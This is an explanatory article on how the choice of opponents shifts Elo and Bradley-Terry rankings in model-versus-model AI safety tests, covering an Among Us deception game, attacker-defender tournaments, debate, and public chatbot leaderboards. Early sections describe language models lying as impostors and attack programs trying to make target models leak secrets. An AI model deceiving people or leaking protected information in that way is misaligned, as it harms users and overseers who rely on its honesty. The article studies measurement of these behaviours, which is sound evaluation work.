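# How the Choice of Opponents Changes Rankings in Model-Versus-Model Safety Tests

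## Tests in which AI models are ranked by playing each other

In a model-versus-model safety test, AI systems, usually large language models (the programs behind chatbots), compete with one another instead of answering a fixed set of questions. One model tries to deceive and another tries to catch it, or one attacks and another defends, or two argue opposite sides before a judge. The evaluator records which model wins and uses the results to give each model a single score, most often an Elo rating like those used in chess. Readers then take the ranking as a measure of how well each model lies, spots lies, breaks safeguards or upholds them.

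A model's rating in these tests depends on the opponent pool, meaning which models took part and how many matches it played against each. A different pool can give the same model a different rating, and sometimes a different rank. How much anyone can conclude from a safety ranking depends on whether it stays the same when the pool changes.

### A game, an attack and a debate

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates do chores around a map while two impostors, whose role is secret, try to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Each model got a Deception Elo rating from its games as impostor and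 a Detection Elo rating from its games as crewmate. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that does something similar with the party game Werewolf and also includes chess and poker.

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a system for running attack tests in rounds. In each round, an attacking program writes a prompt meant to make a target model misbehave, for instance by leaking a secret. A defending program may block the prompt, rewrite it or let it through, and may also filter the reply. A language model then judges and scores the exchange. The attack success rate is the share of rounds in which the attacker achieved its declared aim, and the defence rate is the share in which it obtained nothing. Both rates depend on the target model as well as on the attacker and defender. In one run of thirty rounds, a deliberately minimal defence blocked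 nothing but still had a perfect defence rate, because the target refused all thirty attacks on its own.

Tournaments repeat such rounds over many pairs of attackers and defenders. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes a series of tournaments held by Amazon, in which attackers and defenders met in multi-turn conversations. *Adversarial Arena* (2026) sets out the general scheme, in which an evaluation pipeline labels each conversation a success or a failure, and attackers and defenders are ranked separately from these labels.

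*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses a complete round robin, in which every pair of debaters meets and each debater argues both stances so that neither benefits from having the easier one. The judge's verdicts are used to calculate an Elo-style rating of persuasiveness. Debate counts as a safety test because people may have to supervise models that know more than they do, and an argument between two strong models might help a weaker judge reach the truth. The evidence for this is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a version in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, and found a significant gain over hearing a single adviser in three of five pairings of models. The gain depended on which models were paired, and appeared where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked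 the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

### Why evaluators use opponents

Fixed tests stop separating models once the models approach full marks, and their questions leak into training data. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give both reasons for preferring games. In a match, the opponent supplies the difficulty, which "scales with the level of competition" (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Golechha and Garriga-Alonso likewise argue that games with several agents do not limit in advance how sophisticated the scheming can get. The US standards agency NIST makes a related case for competitions in which dedicated adversaries hunt for weaknesses, because models increasingly withstand well-known static attacks.

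The other advantage is that nobody has to write an answer key. There is no list of correct replies for an impostor under questioning, but the rules of the game determine who won. Only games have this advantage in full, because attack tests and debates still need a judge, whose mistakes directly affect the ratings. Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by planting known, made-up secrets in the target, so that the judge can tell whether the target leaked one of them or invented another.

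Evaluators want a stable estimate of an ability, either a dangerous one (lying, breaking safeguards) or a protective one (catching lies, resisting attack). This goal is in tension with the reason for choosing the format, which is that the test gets harder as the opponents improve. Because the difficulty changes, the scale has no fixed zero. An unbounded scale, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso count as a merit of Deception Elo, also gives limited information. Once a model beats every opponent in the pool, further wins raise its rating without showing how much better it is.

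Wins may also not reflect the ability a test is meant to measure. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 6,798 games of Among Us between different models and asked the players, before and after each meeting, how likely they thought each of the others was to be an impostor. Crewmates' win-based ratings correlated strongly with the accuracy of those suspicions (r = 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Impostors' ratings hardly correlated with how far their talk lowered the crewmates' suspicion of them (r = 0.22). Two other rating formulas, fitted to the same games, did no better on deception (0.19 and 0.17) and much worse on detection (0.44 and 0.48). Mirakhor concludes that impostors win by killing efficiently and staying alive, and that no rating based only on wins can measure deception. That conclusion may be too strong, because the simulator checked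 players' claims about where they had been and flagged lies to the listeners, which left impostors little opportunity to deceive. Even so, the result is reason enough to interpret "Deception Elo" as skill at winning in the impostor's role.

### The win-rate table

Every such rating is based on a win-rate table, which shows how often each competitor beats each of the others. The table below is part of one from the ten-model poker tournament that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran. Each entry is the percentage of matches that the row model won against the column model.

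| | GPT-5.2 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | – | 58 | 58 | 60 |
| o3 | 42 | – | 52 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 48 | – | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | 50 | 41 | – |

Entries that face each other across the diagonal add up to 100, so four models give six separate numbers and ten models give 45. A rating system replaces those 45 numbers with ten, one per model, which makes a leaderboard readable but can hide how a model does against particular opponents.

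### Elo and Bradley-Terry

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised his system for American chess, whose federation adopted it in 1960. It turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, which for games without draws is the chance of winning. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. After each game the system moves the rating towards the result:

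$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the step. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso start every model at 1500, set $K$ to 32, and treat the average rating of the crewmates as the impostor's single opponent. Suppose an impostor rated 1600 meets crewmates who average 1500. Its expected score is 0.64. If it wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or about 11.5 points, and moves to 1611.5. If it loses, it drops 32 × 0.64, about 20.5 points, to 1579.5. The upset costs more than the expected win earns.

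This is online fitting: the ratings change game by game, recent games weigh more than old ones, and the same games in another order would leave slightly different ratings. That suits human players, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model does neither, so evaluators often prefer to fit all the matches at once, in a batch, with the Bradley-Terry model. Its history, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, is older than Elo's system. Each competitor $i$ gets a score $u_i$, and

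$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

The log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal the difference between the two models' scores, $u_i - u_j$. Multiplying the scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, puts them on the Elo scale, which is why many leaderboards label Bradley-Terry scores "Elo". The usual method is to choose the scores that make the observed results most probable. With those scores, each model's predicted wins, summed over all its games, equal its actual wins, so its rating depends directly on which opponents it played and how often.

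Both formulas use only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged, and the zero point has to be set by convention. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the lowest-rated model in their chess tournament, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0, which puts Gemini 3 Pro at 1325. That figure means "1325 above DeepSeek V3.2 in this tournament" and can't be compared with a 1325 from elsewhere. Similarly, a model whose Deception Elo in *Among Us* exceeds its Detection Elo is further above the pool at deceiving than at detecting, but it doesn't necessarily deceive better than it detects. If two groups of models never meet, even through intermediaries, the results can't be used to determine the rating difference between them, which is why a global ranking needs a connected web of comparisons, as Fang and colleagues note.

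Giving each model a single score assumes additivity, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. In the poker table, GPT-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.5 in 58% of matches, and Opus beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59%, so additivity predicts that GPT-5.2 should beat Sonnet in about 67%. Using o3 as the intermediate model instead of Opus gives a prediction of 58%. The observed figure is 60%. The scores from a Bradley-Terry fit are a compromise between such predictions. The fit is worst when the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because no set of scores can reproduce them.

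Estimates of large rating gaps depend heavily on this assumption. Taken literally, Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 1325 rating points over DeepSeek V3.2 means that it would give up about one game point in every 2,000 games they played. The two models played each other only 40 times, so nearly all of the information about the size of that gap comes from games involving the models rated between them.

### Three questions about a rating

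Three questions matter for a safety ranking, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. Are the ratings precise enough that the same models would get about the same numbers if they played again? Would the models rank in the same order in a different pool of opponents? Do the ratings predict results against the opponents a model will meet in use?

A rating's precision depends on sampling noise, the luck in a finite number of games. Evaluators usually estimate it by bootstrapping. They draw games at random from the record, with repeats, until they have as many as the record contains, then refit the ratings. They do this perhaps a thousand times to see how much the ratings vary. In the chess tournament, this gave Gemini 3 Pro a 95% interval from 1217 to 1428 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated 1297, one from 1205 to 1405, so their order is uncertain. More games would narrow the intervals, but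 a narrow interval shows only that the evaluator has measured performance against this pool precisely. The ratings would still depend on the pool, because every bootstrap sample contains the same models in much the same proportions.

In the poker table, removing one model from the pool reverses the order of two others. A Bradley-Terry fit to all four models, with the same number of matches per pair, puts Claude Opus 4.5 about nine points above o3, mostly because Opus did so well against Sonnet. A fit to the same results without Sonnet's matches puts o3 about nine points above Opus.

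The flip could be a real effect of the pool or a result of noise. If the true win rates obeyed additivity, an exact table would give the same differences with or without Sonnet, so the flip requires some departure from additivity, but chance can produce one. Each pair played 200 episodes of 100 hands. If each episode counts as one match, every entry in the table has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, enough to account for a swing this small. The effect of sample size is clearer in the Werewolf data of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. Samples of 1,000 games had about two cycles each among the eight models. Samples as large as the full set of 31,472 games had an average of 0.047, and the full set had none. It therefore makes sense to check the number of games before attributing an odd ranking to the pool.

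Prediction in use is the hardest of the three, and the best guidance on it comes from work on attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give the hypothetical example of a new attack method that succeeds 65% of the time on a system where an old one succeeds 40% of the time. These rates accurately describe the trials, but concluding that the new method is better also requires a threat model, which specifies which harmful requests matter, under what conditions the attacker works, and what counts as success. The observed rate estimates a quantity that the threat model defines, and confidence intervals cannot correct a comparison of the wrong quantity.

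In a model-versus-model test, the opponent pool partly defines the threat being tested, though evaluators seldom choose it for that purpose. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used popular models, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the top models from five companies. Neither pool included people or programs tuned specifically against one model, though a deployed model may face liars or attackers of either kind.

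## What the mathematics of ratings proves about the opponent pool

In the poker example, additivity would have guaranteed that dropping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from an exact win-rate table left the other rating gaps unchanged. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when additivity fails, at least two schedules of matches among the same competitors lead to different final Elo ratings, however many games they play.

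The proof uses schedules that connect all the competitors without loops. Each schedule has only one route between any two competitors, such as from A to C through B. The ratings can therefore match the log-odds of every scheduled pairing exactly, and the difference between two competitors' ratings is the sum of the log-odds along the route between them. If additivity fails, two routes between some pair have different sums, so that pair's rating gap depends on which route the schedule contains.

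### Ratings follow average win rates

Most tournaments have many loops, and the ratings have to compromise between them by matching each competitor's predicted wins to its actual wins. For a tournament in which every pair plays equally often, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, write this condition as

$$\sum_j p_{ij} = \sum_j \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

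for every competitor $i$, with actual wins per round on the left and predicted wins on the right. (Ratings here are in natural units, not Elo points.)

It follows that a balanced fit ranks competitors by their average win rate against the pool. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They add half a win to both sides of the equation for each competitor, as if it had also played itself. The right side then gives every competitor's expected wins against the whole pool as the same function of its rating. That function rises with the rating, so a competitor that wins more on average must be rated higher. Voting theorists call this ranking method the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues study training chatbots on human preferences, where the "competitors" are candidate answers, but the proof works for any table of pairwise results.

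Suppose one model leads another by two percentage points in average win rate over 17 opponents, which is a lead of 0.34 wins per round. Adding one opponent to the pool reverses their order only if the trailing model's win rate against it is more than 34 percentage points higher than the leader's. Ten near-identical new opponents could reverse the order if the trailing model's win rate against each were four points higher.

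### A cycle and its clones

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. Each wins on average 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 match out of two, so all three get the same rating, which implies a 50% chance of winning any match.

Now add a clone of C, which gets the same results as C against A and B and wins half its matches against C itself. In a round robin A wins 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1 matches out of three, B wins 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.9, and each copy of C wins 1.5. The table is symmetric around C, so we can put C at 0, B at $x$ and A at $-x$. The equation for B is

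$$\sigma(2x) + 2\sigma(x) = 1.9$$

The solution is $x = 0.414$, or 71.9 Elo points. B is now about 72 points above C and A is about 72 below C, which puts B about 144 points above A. Those ratings imply that B beats A in 70% of their matches, even though A still wins 90% of them.

A second clone changes the equation to $\sigma(2x) + 3\sigma(x) = 2.8$. The exact solution is $x = \ln 2$, because $\sigma(2\ln 2)$ is 4/5 and $\sigma(\ln 2)$ is 2/3, and 4/5 + 3 × 2/3 = 2.8. B is then 120.4 points above C, and its predicted win rate against A is 80%. As the number of clones grows, B's lead over C approaches 382 points, the gap that corresponds to a 90% win rate, and the match between A and B has almost no effect on the ratings.

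Ratings depend on the mix of opponents, not the size of the pool. If A, B and C each have one clone, all six models tie. Doubling the number of matches against C gives A and B exactly the same ratings as adding a copy of C, so an evaluator can produce the same distortion without a clone by running extra games against whichever model is cheapest.

Exact copies are easy to remove from a pool, but near-copies are harder because, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out, nobody can tell in advance whether two different-looking neural networks behave differently. In the poker results from the previous section, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be near-copies. They did almost equally well against GPT-5.2 and against o3, although Opus usually beat Sonnet. A pool with several models from one developer may count one style of play several times.

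Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that near-copies can also substantially change a standard Bradley-Terry fit with a penalty on extreme scores. Their remedy gives each alternative less weight the more it resembles the others, which keeps the scores stable when near-copies are added. They tested both methods on a language model's answers to a single prompt, with language models as judges, and adding near-copies changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one. Their paper, too, is about training on preferences, where the similarity of two answers can be computed from their text. An evaluator using the method in a tournament would first have to decide what makes two models similar.

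### A reversal without a cycle

The order of two models can flip even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A is favoured against both B and C, and B is favoured against C, so the natural order is A, B, C.

If only A and B play, A ranks 35 Elo points above B. The table below shows what happens when C joins and every pair plays equally often.

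| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Wins per round | Fitted Elo (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 166 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.90 | 1.35 | 217 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0 |

B now ranks 51 points above A, although A still wins most of their matches. Before C was added, A led B by 0.1 wins per round. B gets 0.3 more wins per round against C than A does, so B now leads by 0.2.

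When substituted back into the formula, the ratings imply that A beats B 42.7% of the time, A beats C 72.3% and B beats C 77.7%. Each figure is off by 12.3 percentage points, but the totals still match because each competitor's two errors cancel out. An evaluator can't detect these errors from the ratings alone and has to compare the predictions with the table, pair by pair.

It doesn't take many matches against C to change the order. If A and B each play C one third as often as they play each other, they tie, and if they play C more often than that, B leads. If A and B never meet and each plays only C, adding the log-odds along the route from A to C to B puts B 311 points ahead. So the same three win rates can produce any gap between A leading by 35 points and B leading by 311, depending only on the schedule.

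Whether B should rank first depends on the purpose of the ranking. B is better than A at beating an opponent drawn at random from this pool. If the pool resembles the opponents a model will meet in use, that may be what the evaluator wants to know. But the ranking misleads a reader who takes it to mean that B would beat A.

### Splitting the table into scores and a remainder

Balduzzi and colleagues split a win-rate table into a part that scores can express and a cyclic part that they can't. They convert every win rate to log-odds, then give each competitor a score equal to the average of its row, counting its match against itself as zero. The differences between these scores are the expressible part, and subtracting them from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part. The cyclic part is zero for every pair exactly when the log-odds around every triangle (A against B, B against C, C against A)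 add up to zero, which is another form of the additivity condition.

A ten-model table contains 45 separate numbers. Nine are enough to determine the score differences, and the other 36 describe the cyclic part. Giving each model a single score therefore leaves out most of what the table could contain, although those 36 numbers may all be small in practice.

For the example without a cycle, the split in Elo points is as follows.

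| Pair | Log-odds in the table | Part that scores express | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 34.9 | −80.5 | 115.4 |
| B over C | 381.7 | 266.3 | 115.4 |
| C over A | −70.4 | −185.8 | 115.4 |

The cyclic part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 115 points each, even though C loses to A. The name is misleading, because a table can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. A cyclic part means that the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C don't sum to the log-odds of A beating C. In the earlier 90% cycle, the scores are all zero and the cyclic part is the entire table, at 382 points per pair.

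The scores from this split differ from fitted Elo ratings because averaging log-odds gives more weight to lopsided results. They put B 81 points above A, while the fit put it 51 above. In the best-known illustration of cloning, Balduzzi and colleagues add one copy to a 99% cycle. Their averages put B about 200 points above C, while fitted Elo ratings for the same table would put it only about 90 above. Cloning would still distort an Elo leaderboard, but by less than in the published example.

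Balduzzi and colleagues also give an example from actual play between two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The version built on a value network beat the one built on a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues used the split between transitive and cyclic parts to build a multidimensional Elo, which keeps some of the cyclic part. They also proposed Nash averaging, an equilibrium rating that doesn't change when copies of a player are added.

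Hamilton and colleagues use the split to measure intransitivity. They add 1 to the overall sizes of the cyclic and expressible parts, then divide the first by the second. They call a table predominantly transitive if the result is below 1. The 90% cycle scores 6.4. A table can count as predominantly transitive and still have an unstable ranking. The example without a cycle scores about 0.7, yet adding C reverses the order of A and B.

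### Transitive but not additive

In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023) argue that this kind of table is common. They call a game transitive if, whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. Additivity is a much stronger condition because it also fixes how often A beats C.

In one family of three-player tables, player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$ and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$, where both probabilities are above one half. All of these tables are transitive, with player 1 on top. Comparing total wins shows that Elo nevertheless ranks player 2 first whenever $3\gamma < 1 + \delta$. For instance, if player 2 beats player 3 in 90% of matches, player 1 has to win more than 63.3% of its own matches to rank first.

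Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. In a transitive game,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)\big)$$

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. A player with high consistency beats weaker players reliably and also loses reliably to stronger ones. The example without a cycle fits this form exactly. One solution gives A a strength of 4.35 and a consistency of 0.09, B a strength of 2.20 and C a strength of 0, with B and C both at consistency 1. A is the strongest of the three but wins by small margins, and a single score has no way to record that. (An exact fit is no evidence for the formula here, since any three-player table without certain wins can be fitted with two numbers per player, cycles included.)

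The evidence from real games supports the title, with some reservations. Bertrand and colleagues used more than 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and more than 1.7 million tournament games of the strategy game StarCraft II. For chess, once they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, the main component of the table was fully transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 meetings. On a collection of game tables made mostly by computer players, their method usually predicted hidden entries better than Elo did, which suggests that additivity fails there enough to affect prediction. But their transitivity test covers only the largest component, so it could miss smaller cycles.

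### Where Elo settles when its assumption is false

Hamilton and colleagues proved that for any fixed schedule that connects all the competitors, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, even when no set of scores fits the results. A Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited data would give the same set. Ratings that are updated after every game never settle there, since each result still changes them, but on average the updates move them towards it.

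The step size also matters. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (2018) proves that if an evaluator repeatedly applies the classical update to the same results and the ratings converge, they reach one particular limit. It also gives an example in which one of two players wins three games out of five in every period, but the rating never converges because the step is too large, and it jumps back and forth between two values.

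Even a settled rating depends on who played whom, because playing more games removes only the noise. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) gives a cautious bound on how many games are needed to limit that noise. For ten competitors, about 1,520 games per pair are enough to give a 95% probability that every competitor's predicted wins per round are within half a win of the prediction from a fit to the true win rates.

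### The case for Elo

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives the most thorough defence of single-score ratings. It tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models, and rejected the model on all eight. It then compared how well several rating systems predicted each match from the earlier ones. On seven of the eight sets, the best predictions came from Elo or one of two close relatives, Glicko and TrueSkill, which also give each player a single skill score. In tennis, Elo had an average error of 0.624, compared with 0.637 for a system with several numbers per player and 0.682 for one that tracked only each pair's own record. Guessing 50% every time would give an error of 0.693.

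Their explanation divides the prediction error into the error that even the best possible fit would make because the model is wrong, and regret, the extra error from having to learn the ratings along the way. They show that Elo's average regret per match is at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$, for $N$ players and $T$ matches, even when the model is wrong and players' abilities change. A table of all pairs has no such modelling error, but it contains about $N^2/2$ numbers to learn. With few matches per player, regret dominates and Elo predicts better. With many matches, the richer systems can predict better than Elo. In their experiments, this change came at very roughly 1,000 matches per player.

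This is a good argument for using Elo to predict the next match in the same tournament, but it doesn't extend to a different pool of opponents. The regret bound compares Elo with the best single set of scores for the matches that took place, and different matches would have a different best set.

Tang and colleagues prove a result about rankings that is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. With unlimited data, Elo recovers the true order under two conditions. The first is strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that a higher-ranked player does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. The second is balanced matchmaking, meaning that some players may appear more often than others, but the choice of a player's opponents must not depend on which player it is. The result follows from Elo's link to average win rates, since a player that does at least as well against every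 opponent has at least as high an average, whatever the mix of opponents.

Clones can't reverse the order in such a pool, but they can distort the gaps between ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Ratings fitted to these three win rates imply that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the implied figure falls to little more than 60%, though the order remains A, B, C.

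Both conditions can fail. The example with no cycle breaks the first, because A ranks above B but does worse against C. A five-player example from Tang and colleagues breaks the second. The order is consistent, and player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of matches. But player 3 plays only player 5, the weakest, and wins 99% of the time, while player 2 faces players 1 and 4. Elo therefore puts player 3 about 640 points above player 2. Bootstrapping doesn't reveal the problem, because with 10,000 simulated games the two players' intervals are far apart and in the wrong order.

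Unbalanced matchmaking is normal in practice. In seven of the eight sets of results, including Chatbot Arena's, strong competitors tended to meet other strong competitors. An evaluator who controls the schedule can avoid this by running a full round robin, but no schedule can create strong stochastic transitivity, which is a property of the models.

### The size of the effect

None of these results shows how much real rankings move. Hamilton and colleagues prove that some pair of schedules gives different ratings, but the difference could be a fraction of a point or hundreds of points, and the worked examples use win rates chosen to make it visible. Rejecting the Bradley-Terry model doesn't show the size of the effect either. The Chatbot Arena data contained about 1.5 million votes on 129 models, enough for a test to detect departures from additivity too small to affect any ranking. Tang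 and colleagues found that a richer model fitted those votes hardly better than Elo did, even in hindsight, which suggests that the cyclic part is small there. But those votes came from people choosing the better of two answers, so the result may not carry over to adversarial tests, in which opponents try to deceive or break each other.

Measuring the cyclic part directly takes a lot of data, because every pair's win rate must be estimated without relying on the assumption being tested. In simulations with just three players, Hamilton and colleagues needed more than 1,000 games per pair for a precise value, though far fewer gave a rough indication. An alternative that needs less data is to remove one model at a time from an existing tournament, refit the ratings, and count how many of the other models change places.

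## Experiments and re-analyses on public language-model leaderboards

Public chatbot leaderboards have produced real win-rate tables with dozens of models and, in one case, well over a million votes. On the best known, Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or a tie. Some other leaderboards use a language model as the judge. On both kinds, the two models answer separately and neither tries to deceive, catch or break the other, so experiments on these leaderboards test the rating method rather than safety contests.

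Chatbot Arena at first used online Elo, which raised an early worry about the order of the matches. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the same votes in a different order could give different ratings, especially for models of similar strength. Chatbot Arena later switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which does not depend on match order. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a leaderboard for answers based on scientific literature, gives order sensitivity as a reason for also using Bradley-Terry. The switch does not settle how changing the opponents affects the rankings.

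### Removing one model

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested how removing one competitor affects the ranking of the others in seven sets of pairwise results. In each set, they estimated which competitor's removal would change the ranking most, deleted that competitor and all its matches, and refitted the ratings of the rest. Their main set, Arena 55k, contains 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena on 64 models.

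| Results | Share of matches removed | Competitors that moved | Largest move (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena 55k (human votes) | 6.2% | 28 | 10 |
| Chatbot Arena with AI judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 14.1% | 2 | 2 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 23.2% | 5 | 2 |
| MT-Bench (expert judges) | 30.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Basketball, 50 NBA teams | 0.5% | 27 | 13 |
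| Tennis, 10 top men | 24.1% | 2 | 2 |

In Arena 55k, 28 of the 63 remaining models changed rank, but the reported drop in rank correlation means that only about 29 of the 1,953 pairs of models (1.5%) switched order. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers looked for the most disruptive removal.

Some of the movement may be noise. Arena 55k has about 28 votes per pair of models, and deleting one model removed about 3,560 votes. Deleting that many votes at random would also make closely rated models swap places. The experiment didn't include random deletion as a control, so it can't separate the effect of losing an opponent from the effect of losing data.

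Competitors with more matches tended to be more influential, though the correlation was modest (0.41). The basketball result is an exception, because the team whose removal moved 27 others had played in 0.5% of the games, compared with 4% for the average team.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that deleting five well-chosen votes from Arena 55k, or reversing three, replaced the top model, whereas changing thirty votes at random barely affected the order. Adding nine matches also replaced it, even when the researchers chose only which models met and the higher-rated model always won. This comes close to changing first place through the choice of matchups alone, although in real matches the higher-rated model sometimes loses.

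These numbers are small mostly because the leading models were so close. When the researchers required non-overlapping confidence intervals in the new order, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between ranks 22 and 23 in Arena 55k, the number of deletions rose from two to 19, which is still a tiny share of the votes.

### Uneven schedules and retired models

Chatbot Arena's schedule is far from a round robin. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million votes on 243 models. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Between January and March 2025, the most heavily used models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's matches, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka.

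They also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving matches, although the leaderboard's published code listed only 47 as retired. This was true of about 88% of models with public weights and 80% of proprietary ones.

LMArena's operators defended the uneven sampling in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They wrote that they show the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that large labs often have several of the best models. The news site The Decoder reported that the operators said the study contained factual errors, and that they were reviewing some of its recommendations, including fairer selection of models.

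The operators' explanation addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical concern. Showing strong models more often gives them more weight in the opponent pool, so if additivity fails, the ratings depend partly on a schedule the operators designed for another purpose.

Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation how retiring a model could distort a ranking. Four models, A to D, compete on two kinds of task. B beats D in 90% of matches on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first thousand matches come mostly from the first task, and the next thousand shift towards the second. If D retires halfway, B keeps its early wins over D and avoids the later losses. B and C then rank higher, and A and D lower, than when all four models play to the end.

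The researchers treat the ranking without retirement as the true one. That is debatable, because it also mixes the tasks in proportions they chose, and someone interested in present-day performance might prefer to drop the old votes altogether. Still, the mechanism is plausible for a real leaderboard. A retired model's results continue to affect its former opponents' ratings, and the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

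In a second simulation, seven models with known ratings played 2,000 matches. The fit recovered the true order when every model could meet every other, but got the order of the bottom four wrong when each could meet only a few opponents. The simulated matches followed the Elo formula, so additivity held, and the errors came from too few links between groups of models. Retiring models could similarly reduce the number of links on the real leaderboard, but the simulation is not evidence that this has happened.

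### Repeated prompts

A vote depends on the prompt as well as the two models, and many prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing exact and near duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20% on average.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied what such redundancy does to ratings. They began with a simulation in which developers keep releasing models designed to get the highest rating. Each model has a level of ability in several skills, and each prompt calls for some mix of those skills. A model's average margin over the other models is

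$$\bar p \cdot (m_i - \bar m)$$

where $m_i$ lists the model's skills, $\bar m$ is the average model's skills and $\bar p$ is the average mix of skills that the prompts require. The quickest way to increase this margin is to improve whichever skill the prompts call for most. Over 32 runs, the models that chased Elo became steadily more specialised in skills that the initial prompts happened to over-represent. Adding new prompts chosen because they separated the existing models well, a common practice in building benchmarks, made the specialisation worse. When developers instead chased an equilibrium rating, which measures a model against the prompts and opponents that an equilibrium selects, the models continued to improve across different skills.

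The choice of opponents doesn't affect the order of the models in this formula. The formula subtracts the models' average from each model's score, so with a fixed set of prompts, adding a thousand copies of one model would shift every score by the same amount. The simulation therefore shows a bias from repeated questions but can't show one from repeated opponents.

Their second experiment used real answers by 17 models to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers to each prompt. It also ranked first among the 17, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured its own answers. They then added extra copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Once they had added 250 copies, a third of the enlarged set, its Elo rank had dropped substantially. Its equilibrium rank remained first even with 500 copies, half of the set.

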